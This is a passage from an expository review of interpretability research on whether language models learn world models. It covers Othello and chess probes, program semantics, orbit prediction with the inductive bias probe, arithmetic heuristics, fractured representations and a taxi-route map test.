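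This encoding suits the task because the network has to predict moves for both players, and the rule is the same for both once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". It also explains why the linear probes for colour did badly. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a weighted sum can't compute this, just as it can't compute whether two bits differ. Nanda and colleagues altered a disc by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed the disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased it.

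By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's later definition, only the colours on the board count as learned, because the network had to infer them, whereas the list of moves itself shows which squares are empty. A probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step.

The network can also predict moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty, since most of those are legal moves anyway. Yet altering the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board as well.

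The network's representation of the board is also weaker for squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues found that the training signal from the next move had no clear effect on how the network represents these squares. They connect this with later evidence that the board representation is fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves.

The result from Othello-GPT, a small network trained for one purpose, also holds for other architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a measure that needs no labelled examples, and that the models' board features were very similar. None of these experiments tested whether a network could use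 its representation of the board for a new task.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Random games cover the possible positions evenly and contain no habits or strategy, an advantage that real text lacks. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the linear methods had given poor results on the Othello network trained on human games. He suspected that the network had too few training games, so he trained two small transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The games were in ordinary chess notation, which the models processed one character at a time.

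The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's vector from the model's activity, and removed the piece from the real board. The altered model then made legal moves 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the unaltered model, which typically failed because it tried to move the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the model's activity.

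The games also have a latent variable that isn't on the board, the skill of the players. Lichess records it as an Elo rating, a number that rises when a player wins, but the training text didn't include the ratings. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained one. The untrained score is well above chance, so the moves alone reveal something about skill, but the trained model had extracted much more. Representing skill would help a model predict moves, because a beginner and an expert will often play different moves in the same position.

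He then averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a skill vector. The table gives the larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, over 5,000 games.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
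| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model infers that the players are weak and predicts weak play. If so, many of its bad moves in those games were good predictions of how a weak player would continue, and it could play better all along. (Whether a chess model can also outplay the people it learned from is a separate question, which comes up in the section on independent errors.)

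The chess model passes the tests of prediction, representation and use for both the board and the players' skill. The skill result is the closest match so far to the example of the judge who favours local employers, because skill is a trait of the writer that affects which errors the text contains. Evidently a model can track the state of the world and the reliability of the source separately, at least when trained on millions of games.

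### Programs and the steps between

Even when a probe scores well on a trained model, the model's activity might contain only a tidy record of the input, which the probe learns to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this possibility in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

The programs direct a robot on a grid of 64 squares with five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training document contains five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The text never describes the states in between. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to predict the next token in 500,000 such documents. After training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

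While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict where the robot would be at each step, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score. In the second half of training, this score rose in step with the model's ability to write correct programs (*R*² = 0.90 for the linear probe).

The control used the same programs and model activity but changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, every command gets a new meaning; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. Running the same programs under the new meanings gave new robot states, and new probes were trained to read those states from the original activity. If the activity contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

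| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Smaller nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse on the changed meanings, so the activity must contain something about what the commands really do. But the larger nonlinear probe still got 76.1% with entirely invented meanings, so the probe's own computation could account for much of its 82.3% score. The differences between the columns are therefore better evidence than the high scores. Swapping left and right gives the fairest comparison because the robot traces a mirror image of its path, so the new task is about as hard as the old one. However, if a model represents the true path, the mirrored one is also easy to read from its activity, which may be why those differences are small.

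The model passes the prediction test, and there is good evidence that it partly represents the robot's state. Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes the probe's labels but not the model's activity, so it can't establish that the model uses the representation.

The experiment also bears on the octopus argument. According to Jin and Rinard, Bender and Koller had conceded that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had built in the ability to recognise and interpret the tests. This transformer had no such ability built in and was trained to predict the grids like any other tokens. Every program in its corpus was correct, though, so we can't tell how many wrong programs the corpus could have contained without changing the result.

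### Facts that no document states

Games and toy programs have a definite state that researchers can compute, but ordinary text rarely does, so studies of larger models have mostly used indirect methods. One is to spread indirect evidence of a fact across many training documents, then ask the trained model for the fact.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and hidden ones, which were given names such as "City 50337". One hidden city was Paris. None of the training documents contained this fact, and no single distance was enough to identify the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. When asked to name the city, the fine-tuned model answered correctly 56%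 of the time on average across five hidden cities. It could also answer questions such as which country the city was in and what people commonly eat there.

In another experiment, each training example recorded flips of a named coin, and the model had to learn how often the coin came up heads. Telling a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models rarely gave the right probability, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference was enough to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. A model can therefore combine many unreliable observations into an estimate of what produced them, although here the estimate was crude.

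In a third experiment, models trained only on inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions could often write out a function's definition or compute its inverse. They did poorly on more complicated functions. They did only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions they had learned separately.

Putting the training examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on them. With up to 200 examples and no chance to reason in writing, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. It seems to have inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than when given the question.

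These models used the hidden city to answer kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning data, so they pass the test of new tasks, though unreliably. Nobody probed their internal activity, so the evidence that they represent the city comes only from their behaviour. The clues also came from small, specially written fine-tuning datasets, and the models already knew where Paris is from pre-training. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a real pre-training corpus would bury the clues among irrelevant documents, though its greater variety might help.

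### Methods learned from other people's examples

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They started from a model's answers and looked for the pre-training documents that had made those answers more or less likely. They could in principle have removed each document, retrained the model and compared the results, but this would be far too expensive. So they estimated each document's influence with a formula:

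influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and *x* for a document. ∇*L*(*x*, θ) describes how the loss on the document changes with the weights, and ∇*f*(θ) how the probability of the model's answer does. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, which determines how far the document would shift them. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning to predict it also makes the answer more probable. To check the method, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy dropped more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

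They applied it to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million pre-training documents for each of 80 questions. Half of the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest were simple mathematics problems involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. For most of those questions, the top-ranked documents included code or mathematical text that explained how to calculate a slope.

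This is evidence that the models apply a method to new numbers rather than simply retrieving answers. It only partly fits the four tests. The models pass the prediction test on these questions, but Ruis and colleagues did not look for the method in the models' activity or check whether it carried over to other kinds of problem. They also chose tasks that the models already did well, and their sample covered only a small part of the corpus.

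If a model learns a method from worked examples and seldom relies on their final answers, an example with sound reasoning and a wrong final answer might still teach the method. A court opinion that explains reasonable care properly but misjudges the evidence could likewise teach the concept. This is conjecture, because Ruis and colleagues did not compare correct documents with incorrect ones.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence that methods can transfer. It trained language models on abstract, structured data before the usual corpus. This data had no meaningful content, yet it improved later training on language, code and mathematics. The models must have learned something from it that also helps with other data, although better performance alone doesn't show what they learned.

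### Possible and impossible events

A pre-training corpus contains fantasy, lies and nonsense alongside ordinary reports. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues asked whether models trained on such text can tell which events could really happen. They used four categories of event, illustrated by cooling a drink with ice (commonplace), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (nonsensical).

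For each pair of categories, they took matching sentences, recorded the model's activity at the final full stop, and subtracted one sentence's activity from the other's. The average of these differences is a vector that points from one category towards the other. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along the vector. An average cannot learn complicated rules, so the probe itself could contribute little to the classification. The original sentences in all four categories were about equally common in real text, so a model could not separate the categories by frequency alone.

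Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a news release about the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy even in telling improbable events from impossible ones. The vectors worked well in models with at least 2 billion weights but gave mixed results in smaller ones. They also carried over to new kinds of impossibility. For example, vectors built from violations of physics also worked on violations of biology, such as a person born with two wings.

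The models' output probabilities were a much worse guide. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking improbable events above impossible ones. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than to an unlikely but possible alternative, presumably because brakes are more closely related to cars. On similar sentences, Lepori and colleagues found that the probabilities were consistently misleading but the vectors still distinguished improbable events from impossible ones. So a model can contain this information even when its probabilities rank the events wrongly.

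The vectors also matched human uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used either the vectors or the sentence's probability to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table gives three predictions for Gemma 2 9B, each made without using people's answers for that sentence.

| Someone is about to stay awake for... | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from probability |
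|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This is good evidence that general-purpose models trained on ordinary text, including its errors, represent the state behind the text. We can't tell from it whether the false and fantastical text helped or hurt, because the researchers had no version of the same model trained without that text.

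The evidence that models use these vectors is weaker. Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to the activity of two small models as the models completed sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. The vector for impossible events changed this to a song or a video game, and the vector for nonsense changed it to a smile. Other completions were broken text or still quite ordinary. On average, the completions became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to nonsensical. But the researchers compared them only with completions from unaltered models, and a random vector of the same size might also have made the text stranger.

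## Can a model predict accurately without the concept?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. He could then predict their positions precisely, but he couldn't explain the ellipses or apply them to anything except orbits. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's laws. They used the test of new tasks from the first section, which the Othello-GPT and chess experiments did not include.

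### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples never settles how to treat new inputs, so any learner has to extrapolate. Its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others is its inductive bias. If pre-training has led a model to sort inputs by some hidden state, the model should extrapolate by that state even on an unfamiliar task. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

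1. Choose a candidate world model, meaning a function φ that assigns every input to a state.
2. Make a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For yes-or-no outputs, flip a coin for each state and give the result to every input in that state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new coin flips. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
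5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs in the same state, and for pairs in different states.

Let *m* be a fine-tuned copy of the model, and *x* and *x*′ two inputs. The probe has two measures, with probabilities taken over all the datasets and pairs:

R-IB = *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

R-IB is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike ("respects" state), and D-IB is high if it treats inputs in different states differently ("distinguishes" state).

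For a toy case, suppose there are two states, careful and careless. Each dataset has two examples, a careful shopkeeper and a careless builder, and a coin flip decides the label of each. The fine-tuned model then labels four new people: a careful and a careless shopkeeper, and a careful and a careless builder. A model that sorts by care gives the careful builder the careful shopkeeper's label. A model that sorts by workplace gives him the careless builder's label instead. Averaged over the four possible results of two coin flips, the scores are:

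| How the model extrapolates | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By care | 1 | 0.5 |
| By workplace | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same label for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the model that sorts by care gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because two coins land the same way half the time. Neither measure is enough alone. A model that gives everyone the same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that labels people at random has the same D-IB as one that sorts by care. The scores below are rescaled so that 1 is perfect on both.

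Unlike a linear probe, the inductive bias probe shows whether the model relies on the state when it learns something new. Its result also doesn't depend on how the model encodes the state, so it avoids the choice between "black" and "mine" that greatly affected the Othello probes.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave every bin its own token, and trained a 109-million-weight transformer to predict the next positions. The predictions were very good. One step ahead, the squared error on new solar systems was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted no movement. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

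In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how well one input's prediction can be worked out from another's. They compared the transformer with a simple model that had access to the true state. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

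They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

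A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model can't learn the mass from positions alone. That could have made the task impossible, but in the experiment with our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the masses dropped out. In the other experiment, they gave the model two true forces from each test system, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

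The five formulas may not reflect five separate laws inside the network. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the formulas may differ between samples because of noise in bad predictions. Vafa and colleagues write in places that the model applies a different law to each sample, but the result better supports their more cautious wording, that it extrapolates *as if* it did. Still, the model clearly wasn't using Newton's law, and you couldn't tell that from its excellent orbit predictions.

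### Positions grouped by legal moves

The researchers also tested two domains with a finite number of states. In the first, a walker moves along a line of up to five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The only rule is that the walker can't step off either end. The second is Othello. They compared transformers with several other architectures, including the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

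| Network | Legal top predictions | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line of five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, line of five positions | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, Othello | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both transformers almost never broke the rules, but neither reliably extrapolated by position. On the line, scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, an untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures pre-training did not make the transformer more likely to sort games by their boards.

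Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models instead sorted states by their legal next moves. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a model could treat them as the same state and still never predict an illegal move. In Othello, many different boards have the same legal moves. To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and every architecture scored lower on the first group in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves.

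This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that squares that don't affect the next move are represented less well. It also shows how far a trained network can be from the ideal predictor, which must distinguish two boards if their differences will matter later in the game. The Othello transformer had merged such boards only partly, since merging them completely would have brought its score on the first group close to 0.

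In a less noticed part of the same experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks that depend only on the board, and pre-training did help the transformer with all three.

| New task | Untrained transformer | Pre-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
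| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So pre-training taught the transformer something useful about the board, even though the transformer didn't rely on the board by default when extrapolating from 100 examples. The probe scores also covered only the first ten moves of a game. I would therefore be wary of treating those scores as evidence that the network had no model of the board, especially given the successful interventions on Othello-GPT.

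### A different set-up finds Kepler, then Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had failed. They started with its tokens, the 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin has a random vector at the beginning of training, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and used a linear probe to try to read each bin's coordinate from its vector. The fit was only moderate (*R*² of about 0.86), and a circular orbit represented by these vectors appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions with this much distortion would have trouble computing the distances it needs to compute gravity.

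In smaller experiments on simple waves, the quality of the map followed a regular pattern. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens,

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*¹·³³ / *D*¹·¹⁵

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data eventually slowed, whereas cutting the number to 128 helped a great deal.

The alternative is to drop the tokens and have the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this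 version predicted orbits better than the token version at every dataset size they tried.

The network still didn't learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The network had learned Kepler's solution, which describes the orbit as an ellipse. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse.

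| Past positions available | Fit for the ellipse (*R*²) | Fit for the force (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

It is easy to see why two positions favour Newton. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position at step *t*, *M* is the mass of the sun and Δ*t* is the time between steps, the next position is roughly

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − (*GM* **r**ₜ / |**r**ₜ|³) Δ*t*²

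The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions can't trace out much of an ellipse, so it has to calculate something like that pull.

This result refutes any claim that transformers can't learn to represent Newtonian forces from orbits. But it also supports much of Vafa and colleagues' argument, because a developer who picked the model with the lowest error would have picked one that used Kepler's solution instead of Newton's. The networks with longer contexts fitted an ellipse to the orbit, and they predicted better over many steps because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Newton's solution appeared only after researchers who already knew the law chose the context length that suits it.

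The long-context network did represent a concept, the shape of the ellipse, which is a latent variable that helps determine the positions. So a model that predicts well may have learned a concept behind the data, but not the one a researcher has in mind.

The evidence for the Newtonian network is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their network would apply its forces to a new task. Some of the good fit may also not show that the network learned the force. The equation above makes the horizontal and vertical parts of the force close to a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so a probe might find them in any network that predicts well from two positions. The total size of the force is not such a sum, so finding it is better evidence. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set-up than the original,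 with a single time interval and a sun of fixed mass.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

The orbit models were built for one purpose, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied general-purpose language models: Pythia, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It examined what happens inside these models when they complete a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". A model might have memorised the answer, or learned a general procedure like the one children learn for subtracting in columns.

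To find the relevant parts of each model, they ran it on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", copied one component's activity from that run into the run on the original prompt, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

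Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another kind responded when the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, a rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, adding one for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding one for results below 165 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

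Two further interventions support this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. When they switched off 25 neurons per layer belonging to the rules relevant to a particular prompt, accuracy fell almost to zero. Switching off the same number of neurons belonging to irrelevant rules reduced accuracy much less.

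The mechanism also explains some of the errors. Prompts that the model got wrong had, on average, slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a later study of the same kind of problem, found a more orderly method. The three language models it studied represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's position along a line with its position around circles. The models combine the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, which later layers use to produce the answer. The method resembles adding hours on a clock. On a circle with ten steps, moving 6 steps from 0 and then 7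 more ends at 3, the last digit of 13.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be detecting a position on a circle with two steps, and a neuron that responds to a range could be detecting a position along the line. Nikankin and colleagues had already discussed earlier evidence of such periodic features and argued that these features were only part of the mechanism. They also note two limits of their work. They defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit.

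The arithmetic results make it hard to say whether a model has a concept. A large set of partial rules that covers nearly every case below 1,000 is much more than memorisation, but there is no reason to expect it to work on numbers of any length. The same may be true of some representations that pass the probe and intervention tests. One Othello model, for example, represented the board but seems to have computed it piecemeal. An analysis cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) found that the model updated its board through many narrow rules, such as one for a move on a particular square when two particular neighbours are occupied.

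### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues think this is typical of networks trained in the usual way. They hypothesize that such networks tend to form *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as separate ways of counting bricks and apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if the kind of object changes the count. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and stays separate from the others.

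Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. Every neuron has a level of activity at every pixel, so a researcher can display each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds the final image.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15 variants. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by the standard method to reproduce the skull. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks' internal structure differed. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no symmetry until its output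 layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the image.

The skull experiment by Kumar and colleagues clearly shows that identical outputs can come from very different mechanisms. Its implications for models that have to generalise are less clear. The training data covered the entire picture, so learning the skull's symmetry would have helped the network little. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and if the compression argument is right, reusing one mechanism should help it do so. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

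They also offer some evidence from large models, all of it behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. The newer GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed when asked to replace words in a sentence. That comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing a word and leaving the rest unchanged can make a sentence ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise with a list of numbers.

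Kumar and colleagues don't think GPT-4's success settles whether it has the concept. The model might have unified its ways of counting, or it might have separate ways that now cover more cases. They are right that behaviour can't easily distinguish these possibilities, so someone has to examine the model's internals. But that also means GPT-3's failures are little evidence about later models.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied small transformers and came to a more hopeful conclusion. They generated text from five independent hidden processes, and each token combined the outputs of all five. There were 432 possible tokens, and nothing visible in them showed that there were five processes. A network could track every combination of the processes' states, which would take 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which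 would take only 10. In the trained transformers, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, and each process was represented in a nearly separate part of that activity.

The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking each process separately loses information. The transformers still learned a separate representation of each process first, within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded these representations, which improved their predictions, but when there was only a little, they kept the processes separate throughout training.

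This is good evidence against entanglement, at least when the data consist of independent parts. It is much weaker evidence about fracture. Kumar and colleagues would expect duplicate mechanisms to form when a network encounters one concept in several different settings, but here every process contributed to every token in the same way.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a later philosophical account, accepts that some networks find simple structures that apply across their whole domain while others end up with a patchwork. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training objective intended to produce unified factored representations and tests it on modular arithmetic. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that networks with such representations keep old abilities better when they learn new ones, but that these representations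 are rare among those that solve a given problem.

Fracture would matter for a corpus with doubtful outcomes. Suppose that most of the wrong verdicts among the 1,000 court opinions concern accidents in shops. The sound verdicts about building sites can help correct what a model learns from the shop cases if it has one representation of reasonable care, but not if it has a separate rule for each workplace. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

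### From small models to large language models

The orbit, Othello and skull networks each learned from one narrow kind of synthetic data, and there are reasons to expect a large language model to do better. In the orbit data, force affected only the next position, so a network that could predict positions another way could ignore force. A language model's training text includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law, derive it and use it to solve problems, so a representation of force helps the model predict many kinds of text.

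However, learning to write about a law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when nobody mentions it. Vafa and colleagues tested three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asking for the force at the others. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces "outcomes". Within one solar system, the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though their training data must have included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and each model had to write out hundreds of numbers in one answer, so some of the errors may have had little to do with physics.

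The arithmetic results are the best evidence that accurate prediction without the concept isn't limited to toy models. Sums are common in ordinary text, yet Llama 3 still relied on a collection of partial rules when it had to answer immediately. This finding doesn't extend to a model that writes out its working, because it can carry out a general procedure one step at a time.

However, Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large models also represent independent parts of the world separately, because the models have too few dimensions to track every combination of those parts. Their experiments covered only small networks, so this is still a prediction.

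The full inductive bias probe would be a more direct test. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the three proprietary models, and the probe takes a lot of compute because it needs so many fine-tuned copies. A researcher could run it on negligence cases using a model with public weights. She would ask lawyers to label the defendants as careful or careless, randomly assign each group a meaningless filing code, fine-tune copies of the model on a few accidents, and check whether the codes carried over from shops to building sites. She would need to vary the number of examples, because the scores depend on it. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 500 in Othello, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. She should also repeat the test with the cases grouped by workplace and by judge, because a low score for care wouldn't show what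 the model had used instead.

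## Does a wrong answer show that the concept is missing?

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the concept it needed, or it may have the concept and fail to use it in that case. These two failures can look identical in the model's output, as they did in a dispute over transformers that give directions in Manhattan.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of taxi rides on a city street map with 4,580 intersections. Each document gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", but not the intersections along the way. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

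All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost every time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

However, a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it will suggest a legal move in over 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Different positions can allow the same moves for many turns, so a good test has to check longer sequences of moves.

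Their merging test compares two different routes to the same intersection, both with the same final destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that tracks the taxi's position should accept the same ones. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route. The pair passed only if the model gave every token in all 30 a probability above 1% after the other route.

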